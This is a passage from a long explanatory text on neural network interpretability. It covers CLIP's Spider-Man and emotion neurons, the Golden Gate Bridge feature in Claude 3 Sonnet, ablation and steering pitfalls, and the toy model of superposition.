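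The final neurons respond to dog heads with two different appearances, and Olah and colleagues call such neurons multifaceted. Another neuron in the same network is polysemantic because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Spider-Man and the emotion sums

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) consists of an image network and a text network trained together to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image network. Two of the researchers, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh, found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the pictures that most activated each neuron.

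The Spider-Man neuron in CLIP's image network responds to photographs of people in the Spider-Man costume, comics and drawings of him, pictures of the written word "spider", and real spiders. By contrast, a neuron for people in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The text that CLIP's image network responds to is part of the picture, and CLIP's separate text network isn't involved.

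Goh and colleagues compared the CLIP neuron to the Halle Berry cell, a neuron in a patient's brain that also responded to photographs, drawings and a written name. In the course notes by Feucht and Bau, Feucht finds the comparison a little strange because CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions and the patient's brain was not. CLIP can only succeed at that task if it maps pictures to the kind of meaning that captions express, so it is less surprising that it links drawings with words, though she still finds it surprising that single neurons do so. Researchers still dispute what the human recordings show.

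CLIP's Spider-Man neuron illustrates well how abstract a single neuron's response can be. It is weaker evidence that the network has one neuron per concept, because it responds to spiders as well as to the superhero. Goh and colleagues also stress that most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. The network represents them by combinations of neurons, often for related subjects. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to Mike Pence, his vice president at the time, and it helps represent Pence.

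"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines the Trump neuron more carefully than the Spider-Man neuron. The researchers collected about 650 pictures that activated the Trump neuron by different amounts, and one of them sorted the pictures into categories without seeing the activations. Over 90 percent of the pictures with an activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked closely with him. Looking only at the strongest activations would therefore give a misleadingly neat impression.

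Some concepts had neither their own neuron nor an obvious combination of neurons. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often identify employees' personal photographs as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes could identify the neighbourhood. Yet the team found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept didn't seem to break down into parts such as "California" and "city". They suspected the network encoded it as a direction or in some more complicated way.

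The best evidence for combinations in CLIP concerns emotions. English has many more words for emotions than the image network has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues asked how CLIP recognises the rest. They started from a simplified formula for how well a picture matches a caption:

score = xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖).

Here x is the list of activations in the image layer, t is the text network's vector for the caption, and W is a table of learned numbers. The denominator only adjusts for the lengths of the two vectors. For any given caption, Wt is a list with one weight for each image neuron. The researchers calculated these weights for captions such as "I am feeling jealous", then searched for a few neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the others. They also removed some neurons by hand because these responded to pairs of letters or words. This gave sums such as:

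jealous = success + grumpy

bored = relaxed + grumpy

intimate = soft smile + heart − sick.

Each word on the right stands for a neuron, with its exact weight left out. The formula omits some of what CLIP does with the image layer, so Goh and colleagues checked the results by giving the network a blank picture and artificially raising the activation of the most important neuron in each sum. The score for the emotion word went up. This shows that these neurons affect the score in the expected direction, but Goh and colleagues did not report a similar test of each whole sum.

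Each sum pairs a concept with a weighted group of neurons, but the weights are detecting weights, like the filter in the dog example. They show which neurons raise the score for the caption "jealous", not which neurons fire together when a picture shows jealousy. A sum can also be high without its neurons firing together. If the success and grumpy neurons have equal weights, a picture that activates both at 0.5 and a picture that activates success at 1 and grumpy at 0 get the same total from them.

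The sums also seem to include associations that CLIP learned from captions on the internet, so they aren't definitions of the emotions. For example, the sum for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, and the sum for "confident" included a neuron for overweight people.

Another result fits the idea of small groups better. The team trained a linear classifier to recognise the object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using an average of only three of CLIP's neurons per category. The correct category was among the classifier's top five predictions for 56.4 percent of pictures, which is poor by modern standards but impressive for so few neurons. The classifier used neurons for dogs in general to recognise many breeds, including Siberian huskies and cocker spaniels, so the categories shared neurons much as the groups in the invented dog layer did.

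OpenAI also showed that adding text to a picture could change how CLIP classified it. One neuron responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. In a test on 1,000 photographs, this worked 36.4 percent of the time. The result suggests that the neuron influences the classification, but the added text may affect many other neurons too, so changing the neuron directly would be a more precise test.

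### A later look at both networks

Nick Cammarata worked on both *Zoom In* and the CLIP paper, where he discovered that complex emotions could be broken down into simpler ones. He revisited the earlier work in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on the website of the interpretability company Goodfire. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he says that 99 to 100 percent of those in the new version are.

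If this holds up, neurons like the ones for dog heads and Spider-Man may be much more typical than they seemed, at least in networks with a good architecture. Goh and colleagues had already judged 76 percent of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons to be interpretable. However, Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single meaning. He also rejects *Zoom In*'s original interpretation of another circuit, in which a car detector feeds into dog neurons.

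Cammarata proposes that neurons often acquire related meanings as they develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He traces the idea to a short passage in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* about neurons whose meanings seem to be linked by a superficial similarity, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The Spider-Man neuron might also have come to cover both spiders and the superhero because they share a word, but this is a guess, since the original team didn't observe how the neuron developed during training.

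### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The most famous feature in a language model responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it was found with a sparse autoencoder rather than being a single neuron. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then offered to the public. The bridge feature came from the largest autoencoder, which had about 34 million features, although around 65 percent of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

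The feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Some weaker activations were on references to other bridges and monuments, and to landmarks elsewhere in San Francisco. To check this more systematically, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 texts that activated the feature on how well they matched its description. The texts that activated it strongly all matched very well.

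The bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. The team also tested the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after removing any English in brackets. In every language tested, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This would be hard to explain if the feature responded only to particular English words.

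These tests give better evidence that the bridge is present when the feature is active than that the feature is active whenever the bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues found the second property difficult to measure, partly because unbiased collections of texts about a concept are hard to produce. The Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check. The bridge also activated other features. In the smallest autoencoder, for example, it activated a feature for popular tourist attractions such as the Eiffel Tower.

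The team then fixed the feature's activation at ten times its highest normal value while the model wrote, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Of the four examples, this is the clearest evidence that a feature can affect the model's output in the way its label suggests. The researchers had chosen the label by looking at texts where the feature was active, but it also predicted what happened when they activated the feature in an unrelated conversation.

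However, ten times the normal maximum is far outside the range the model usually works in. The experiment shows that the direction can make Claude write about the bridge, but not that Claude needs the direction to do so. Testing that would require suppressing the direction in a conversation about the bridge and seeing whether the model could still discuss it.

The bridge feature is also less directly connected to neurons than popular accounts suggest. It is a direction in the residual stream, not a set of neurons in a single layer. Templeton and colleagues tested whether such features merely copy individual MLP neurons from earlier in the model, using a random sample of features from their smallest autoencoder, which had about a million. For 82 percent of the sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. When they inspected a random set of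 the best-matching neurons by hand, the neurons had almost nothing in common with the features. The bridge feature came from the largest autoencoder, so this result doesn't cover it directly.

A low correlation doesn't rule out a group of neurons that fire together for a feature. Imagine a neuron that switches on for the bridge and for ten other subjects, all equally rare and never present at the same time. Its correlation with a perfect bridge detector would be about

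1/√11 ≈ 0.30,

even though it fires every time the bridge comes up. Several such neurons with different lists of other subjects could identify the bridge together, just as three neurons identified "social security" in the sparse-probing study. But the feature could also come mainly from attention, or from neurons that rarely fire at the same time. Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons one at a time, so their result can't distinguish between these possibilities.

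### How far the examples support co-firing

The table lists the two CLIP results separately, since one concerns a single neuron and the other a combination.

| Example | One neuron or many? | Images or text? | Correlation or intervention? | Relation to co-firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat neuron | One | Images | Correlation, plus a generated image | Resembles it only |
| Dog-head circuit | Many, over several layers | Images | Generated images and reading of weights, with no weight edits | Supports it in part |
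| Spider-Man neuron | One | Images, including written words | Correlation | Resembles it only |
| CLIP's emotion sums | A few, with weights | Images scored against captions | Reading of weights, plus raising single neurons | Supports combinations, without measuring co-firing |
| Golden Gate Bridge feature | A direction in the residual stream | Text and images | Both | Resembles it only |

The cat and Spider-Man neurons are closer to grandmother cells than to cell assemblies, although neither experiment showed that the neuron was the only one for its concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is better evidence for directions than for groups of neurons. The dog-head circuit and the emotion sums show several neurons contributing to one concept, but some of the dog-head neurons fire when others are silent, and nobody checked whether the emotion neurons fire together.

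The three "social security" neurons are less famous than these, but a better example of neurons firing together, because all three fire for the same phrase.

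## Whether the neurons represent the concept or only accompany it

Neurons that fire together whenever a dog is present may still represent something else, such as fur, lawns or the kind of photograph people take of their pets. The argument that they represent dogs has four steps:

1. These neurons fire on dogs.
2. They fire on little else.
3. The network uses their activity as information about dogs.
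4. Therefore, they represent dogs.

To show that the neurons fire on dogs, a researcher needs a wide range of dog pictures, including puppies, drawings and dogs seen from behind. Showing that they fire on little else requires many pictures without dogs, in realistic proportions and with plenty of wolves, cats and empty lawns. The researcher also has to test whether the network uses these activations, by changing them and seeing whether this affects how the network handles dogs in particular. Recording the activations isn't enough, because it doesn't show what would happen if they were different.

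Whether we can conclude that the neurons represent the concept depends on how we define a feature. The conclusion follows for Barez and colleagues, who require only prediction and causal relevance, but someone looking for the variables the network itself uses would require more.

### How many of the firings are on dogs

Suppose a group of neurons fires on 95 percent of dog pictures and 5 percent of other pictures, and 2 percent of all pictures contain dogs. Out of 10,000 pictures, 200 contain dogs, and the group fires on 190 of them. It also fires on 490 of the 9,800 others. The share of its firings that are on dogs is therefore

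190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 28 percent.

If half the test pictures had contained dogs, 95 percent of the same group's firings would have been on dogs. For that share to reach 90 percent in the realistic collection, the group could fire on only about 21 of the 9,800 pictures without dogs.

The group is still informative, because a picture that activates it is 14 times as likely as the average picture to contain a dog. A later layer could combine several such signals into a good dog detector. But calling these "the dog neurons" would be misleading, because they mostly respond to something else.

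Researchers who look only at the pictures that activate a group most can easily miss that it also fires on things other than the concept. If dogs cause the strongest activations, the top 20 pictures may all show dogs, while 490 firings on other things are further down the list.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a unit in AlexNet for which 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed monarch butterflies. An earlier study had counted a unit as an object detector if more than 75 percent of its top 60 pictures showed the same thing, so this one would pass easily. But those 59 were only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection. The unit was active to some degree on 94 percent of the monarchs, but also on about 120,000 other pictures, so monarchs made up only about 1 percent of the pictures that activated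 it. The collection's few other butterfly categories contain far too few pictures to account for the rest.

A higher cutoff removes most of the false alarms but also excludes most of the monarch images. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown property that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. They tested units one at a time, so a group of units might do better.

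Automatic labels for neurons in language models have the same problem. Researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later tested 300 of the highest-scoring explanations. On average, only 64 percent of the words and phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only half of those that activated it fitted the explanation. One neuron, labelled as responding to days of the week, fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

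The original scores were high partly because each was based on just ten excerpts, five of which contained the neuron's strongest activations. An explanation could be wrong about many less common words without lowering its score.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes on several neurons at once. With one neuron, the F1 score was 0.60 if the neuron's explanation matched the concept and 0.29 if the neuron was chosen at random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. A larger group may therefore predict a concept fairly well even if its neurons have no special connection to that concept, so researchers should compare the group with random groups of the same size.

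### Snow, song titles and other confounds

A group of neurons can also do well on the available pictures because it responds to something that happens to accompany the concept. In the best-known example, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They picked 20 training photographs in which all the wolves had snow in the background and none of the huskies did. The classifier was a probe, a logistic regression trained on activations from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

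The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After all 27 saw which parts of each picture had most influenced the prediction, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. Because the researchers created the flaw themselves, the experiment shows how easily people can miss such a problem, but not how often it arises by accident.

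This classifier uses the snow signal, so suppressing that signal would change its answers about wolves. The change would not prove that the signal represents wolves. The third step of the argument therefore requires that the network use the activity specifically as information about dogs. Testing the classifier on photographs of wolves without snow and huskies in snow would show whether it is responding to the animal or to the snow.

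A neuron in a language model can seem to represent different concepts depending on the texts used to test it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, it seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that began with a date. In sentences from novels, the ones that activated it most were about people taking out or handing over objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

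Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the top examples for a neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons, compared with 14 percent of the random selections. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text, and the annotators also found patterns for 82 percent of random directions in activation space. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

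Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ between collections. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten tend to be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Third, people often see patterns that aren't there.

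Some of the directions did have a consistent meaning. For about 2 percent of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked, in all four collections, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. That is far more pairs than chance would produce. Also, their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in BERT's final state for each sentence, which are less likely than MLP neurons to have individual meanings.

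### Switching off selective neurons

Ablation is the most direct way to test whether a network uses a neuron. The researcher fixes the neuron's activation at a value that doesn't depend on the input, usually zero or its average, and measures how much worse the network does. The damage can depend on which value is chosen. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero.

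Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs, are especially important. They measured this as

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095. In one trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.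 They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features in general. A perfect curve detector, for instance, would have low class selectivity, because curves appear in pictures of almost everything.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that a unit's effect on specific classes matters more than its effect on overall accuracy. They ablated a unit that responded to beds in a version of AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point drop in one of 365 categories lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it can easily be missed in the average.

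For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating that unit alone reduced accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 categories exaggerates the effect, but the affected categories were generally related to what the unit detected. For example, ablating a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also affected fountains and hot springs. Ablating more selective units tended to cause larger drops in the worst-affected category.

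Zhou and colleagues also ablated groups of units, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given category. Removing five units reduced accuracy on that category by an average of 28 points, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the network depends on small groups of units for particular categories, and is compatible with the finding that selective units matter little for overall accuracy.

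Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. They trained networks with an extra term in the loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and nearly to zero with a loss of about 2 percent. In another, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 percent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. They also checked that the selectivity hadn't just moved from single neurons to directions.

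A later paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), discusses these results and suggests that selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. It is right to warn against assuming that selective neurons matter, but a network that could have learned to work without dog neurons may still depend on the ones it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning early in training, so it may also be useful only for a time.

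### Backup routes

A network may be using a neuron even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose forty neurons all detect dogs. Removing any one leaves thirty-nine that still do, so a researcher who ablates them one by one might conclude that none matters. Ablating all forty together avoids this mistake, but only if the researcher has found them all.

Other parts of a network can also change what they do after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect and noisy compensation in many later layers of several models. This compensation is surprising because nobody ablates a model during ordinary training or use, so there is no obvious reason for it to develop.

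*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that much of this apparent repair comes from later neurons following the same rules as before, rather than reacting to damage. In a simplified example, the dog neurons add 3 to a network's score for "dog", and a later neuron always responds to them by subtracting 2, so together they contribute 1. When a researcher ablates the dog neurons, the later neuron has nothing to respond to, and its contribution rises from −2 to 0. The score falls by only 1, although the dog neurons had been adding 3 directly.

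Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. They tested the idea on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the signal, and changed their activity by different amounts instead of just removing it. They write the contribution of a later component as

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. A component that switched on only after damage would produce a sudden change at some point, but most of the responses were close to a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of them, which makes them counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which reinforce the signal.

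The researchers selected components whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Apart from a smaller test on GPT-2 small, the evidence comes from one type of question. But the results are a good reason to try several strengths of intervention, because a single ablation can't show whether a backup component became active or an opposing component reduced its effect.

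### Steering outside the normal range

In steering, the researcher strengthens the neurons and checks whether the network behaves as if a dog were present. This avoids the problem of backup routes, but a strong push can have effects that never occur in normal use. Suppose the dog activation normally lies between 0 and 3, and a later neuron computes

ReLU(0.2 × dog activation − 1).

This neuron is always inactive in normal use, because even a dog activation of 3 gives a total of −0.4. If a researcher raises the dog activation to 30, the neuron outputs 5. We can't learn how the network normally handles dogs from any change in behaviour that this neuron causes. The same concern applies to the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which set the feature to ten times its normal maximum.

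*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations away from their natural patterns. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an intervention can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour by a different mechanism from the usual one. Grant and colleagues reduced this risk by modifying a training method to keep the altered activations closer to natural ones. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

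Copying an activation from another real input keeps each neuron within its normal range. Huang and colleagues did this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had the causal role implied by the neurons' explanations. But the test was demanding because each neuron had to carry the concept alone. If the year was stored across several neurons, changing one might have had little effect.

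Copying activations can also create an unnatural pattern across the whole layer. If a researcher copies the dog neurons' activations into the network while it processes a picture of an empty street, each value is normal on its own, but the network may never have encountered that combination.

### What makes a feature fire and what it does

A feature can respond to one thing and affect the output in a different way. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in a language model that fired on phrases about bidding and business competition. From these inputs, it looks like a feature for competitive offers, but when it was active, it made the model more likely to write "war". Together, the inputs and the effect suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "bidding war".

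Researchers usually describe a feature by asking a language model to summarize the texts that activate it most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this with two methods based on the output of the model being studied. One multiplies the feature's direction by the table of weights that the model uses to score possible next words, and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature while the model processes random texts, and records which words' scores change most.

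They then tested each description in two ways. The input test, like that of Shafran and colleagues, compared the feature's activations on sentences written to fit the description with its activations on neutral ones. For the output test, they generated three sets of text, one with the feature amplified and one with each of two random features amplified. A language model had to pick the set that matched the description, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

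Across features from four language models, including ordinary MLP neurons in one of them, descriptions based on inputs were usually better at predicting what activated a feature, while those based on outputs were better at predicting its effects, often by a wide margin. Combining all three methods generally worked best on both tests. Output-based descriptions also helped the researchers find inputs that activated some features that had seemed inactive.

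Saying that a neuron "represents dogs" could mean that dogs activate it or that it makes the model more likely to write about dogs. One neuron might fire on leashes and make the model more likely to write "dog", while another might fire on dogs and make the model more likely to write "leash". Only the second carries information about dogs. What activates a neuron matters most for detecting dogs, while its effects matter most for steering the model.

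Another limitation of the word-scoring method is that it shows only a feature's direct effect on the next word. Ahmad and colleagues note that this measure becomes less reliable further from the output. A dog neuron in an early layer, for example, may affect the output mostly through later neurons.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about networks using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational evidence shows that two things occur together, and interventional evidence shows what happens when someone changes one of them. Counterfactual claims say what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, but the scheme also applies to neurons that fire for a concept such as dogs.

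| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Associational: the neurons are active in dog photographs and rarely in others | One can tell from these neurons whether a photograph contains a dog | The network uses them to recognise dogs |
| Interventional: suppressing the neurons lowers accuracy on dogs | Changing them affects dog recognition in photographs like those tested | These are the only neurons involved, or the effect extends to drawings |
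| Counterfactual: without this activity, the network would have called this dog a cat | The activity made the difference for this photograph | It would make the difference for other photographs |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify. A researcher can run a network again on exactly the same photograph, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial, but the effect of changing some neurons still depends on what else stays fixed. If later neurons react to the change, the researcher has to decide whether their reaction counts as part of the effect.

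Researchers can change the activity of neurons that fire for dogs to test whether it is sufficient for a behaviour and whether it is necessary. Suppose they record these neurons' activations on a picture of a dog and copy them into the network while it processes a picture of a cat. If the network then answers "dog", the activity is sufficient under the tested conditions. To test whether it is also necessary, they can suppress it while the network processes photographs of dogs. If the network still answers "dog", the activity may normally contribute to that answer, with a backup route compensating for its loss.

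Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, some papers showed that a probe could read a concept from a layer but described this in words that suggested the model used the concept. The review was a pilot study and relied heavily on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal. It is therefore probably better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

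## Why one neuron can belong to several features

The InceptionV1 neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars is called polysemantic. A neuron with a single meaning is called monosemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models.

A neuron that fires for both cats and cars belongs to the groups of neurons for both concepts. This could happen because the two concepts share a part, or because people have missed something that all the inputs it fires for have in common. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network may also use the same neurons for unrelated concepts that rarely occur together.

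### Shared parts, missed properties and superposition

In the invented dog layer, the fur neuron belongs to the groups for dogs, wolves and cats because all three animals have fur. The neuron is monosemantic, and it seems to have three meanings only when we describe it by animal.

A missed property is harder to recognise. The café network that gives a discount for dogs and on Tuesdays might have a neuron that fires for both, and someone who didn't know about the discount would call it polysemantic. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the distinction between the two terms, gives a mathematical example. A small network can multiply two numbers by using

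x × y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

A network can multiply two numbers, x and y, by calculating ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4. For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4) / 4 = 15. Some neurons in such a network respond to x + y, so they fire when either number is large. A researcher who varied one number at a time might conclude that these neurons mix two unrelated features, although the network uses their sum to calculate the product. Olah and colleagues considered whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars was detecting a property they share, and rejected that explanation.

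"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" introduced the word "superposition" for a pattern in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer seems to spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs (coauthor Nick Cammarata now rejects this interpretation). The paper explained this as a way to save neurons. Later layers can still distinguish a car from a dog as long as the two don't appear in the same place.

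Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about their cause. Superposition requires a layer to represent more features than it has neurons, but a neuron can be polysemantic without this. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents dogs by the direction (1, 1) and cars by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, although each concept could have its own neuron. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that training may often stop at a solution like this one. If dogs and cars rarely appear together, mixing them causes few errors, so training does little to separate them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions work by Lecomte and colleagues in which noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, produced polysemantic neurons by accident.

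### A toy model of superposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so it's hard to check whether the network has more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter one, h = Wx, with only m numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original:

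x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads the features back out along the same directions, and b is a list of fixed numbers, called biases, that the network adds to the readings. Training minimises the average of

loss = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i. In a network that distinguishes breeds of dog, for example, floppy ears would be more important than most other features.

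In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and five hidden numbers, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important features, each in its own direction at right angles to the others, and did not represent the other 15. As the features became sparser, the network began to represent more than five. The less important features shared directions first, in pairs that pointed opposite ways along the same line. At high sparsity, all the features shared directions. A network without the ReLU represented only the top five at every level of sparsity.

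The simplest case, with two equally important features and one hidden number, shows why sparsity matters. The network can store only one feature, or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. With both stored, if only the first feature is active, the hidden number is positive. The second feature's reading is negative, and ReLU turns it into zero, so there is no error. If both features are active, they partly cancel. The larger one comes out too small, and the smaller one disappears.

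Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. If the network leaves out one feature and always outputs that feature's average value, the average squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both features in opposite directions, the error is p²/3.

| Probability that a feature is active | Error when ignoring one feature | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
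| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison across many levels of sparsity and importance, and also trained networks at each level. Both methods gave sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition, and giving it its own direction.

Interference, the spillover from one feature to another, depends on how much their directions overlap. If only feature i is active, at full strength, the reading of feature j is

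ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j),

where W_j · W_i is the overlap between the two directions. Without the ReLU, any overlap causes an error, whether it's positive or negative. With the ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error when one feature is active at a time, and a negative bias can remove a small positive one.

### Five features in two neurons

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, popularised another small case from the same research. Alexander describes a network that represents five concepts with two neurons, and warns that activating "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

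With five sparse features and two hidden numbers, the feature directions in the toy model point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. (These hidden numbers aren't neurons in Elhage and colleagues' sense, but the arithmetic is the same.) Suppose the features are dog, apple, heart, eye and chair, in that order around the pentagon. The table gives each feature's reading before the bias and ReLU, calculated like the scores in the dog example, with every active feature at strength 1.

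| Feature | Direction | Dog alone | Dog and heart | Dog and apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| Apple | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| Heart | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 | −0.50 |
| Eye | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 | −1.62 |
| Chair | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When dog is the only active feature, its neighbours, apple and chair, also have readings of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 on every feature reduces these to zero and lowers dog's reading from 1 to 0.69. ReLU then sets the negative readings for heart and eye to zero, so only dog remains. Trained networks also make the directions slightly longer, which compensates for the reduction in dog's reading.

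When dog and heart, which aren't neighbours, are both present, the network makes a serious error. Each adds −0.81 to the other's reading, which leaves both at 0.19, and the bias then reduces them to zero. Apple lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, for a total of 0.62, which the bias reduces to 0.31. The network's output therefore includes an apple that wasn't in the input, but no dog or heart.

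The activations for dog and heart add up to (0.19, 0.59), which is the same as an apple at a strength of 0.62, so a later layer that reads only these neurons cannot tell the two inputs apart.

When two neighbouring features such as dog and apple are active together, each has a value of 1.31, which the bias reduces to 1, and the other three features have a value of zero. All five pairs of neighbours come out correctly at full strength, but the other five possible pairs don't.

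This arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. If five features are each active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only about 2 percent of inputs. If each is active half the time, the figure is 81 percent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features of varying importance. When each feature was inactive on 90 percent of inputs, the networks stored all five in a pentagon. At 80 percent, they stored four in two opposite pairs and left out the fifth. When every feature was always active, they stored only two.

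Alexander's version differs only in giving each concept a fixed pair of activations, such as 0.5 and 0 for "dog". In the toy model, a concept is a direction from the origin, so a fainter dog produces smaller activations in the same proportions.

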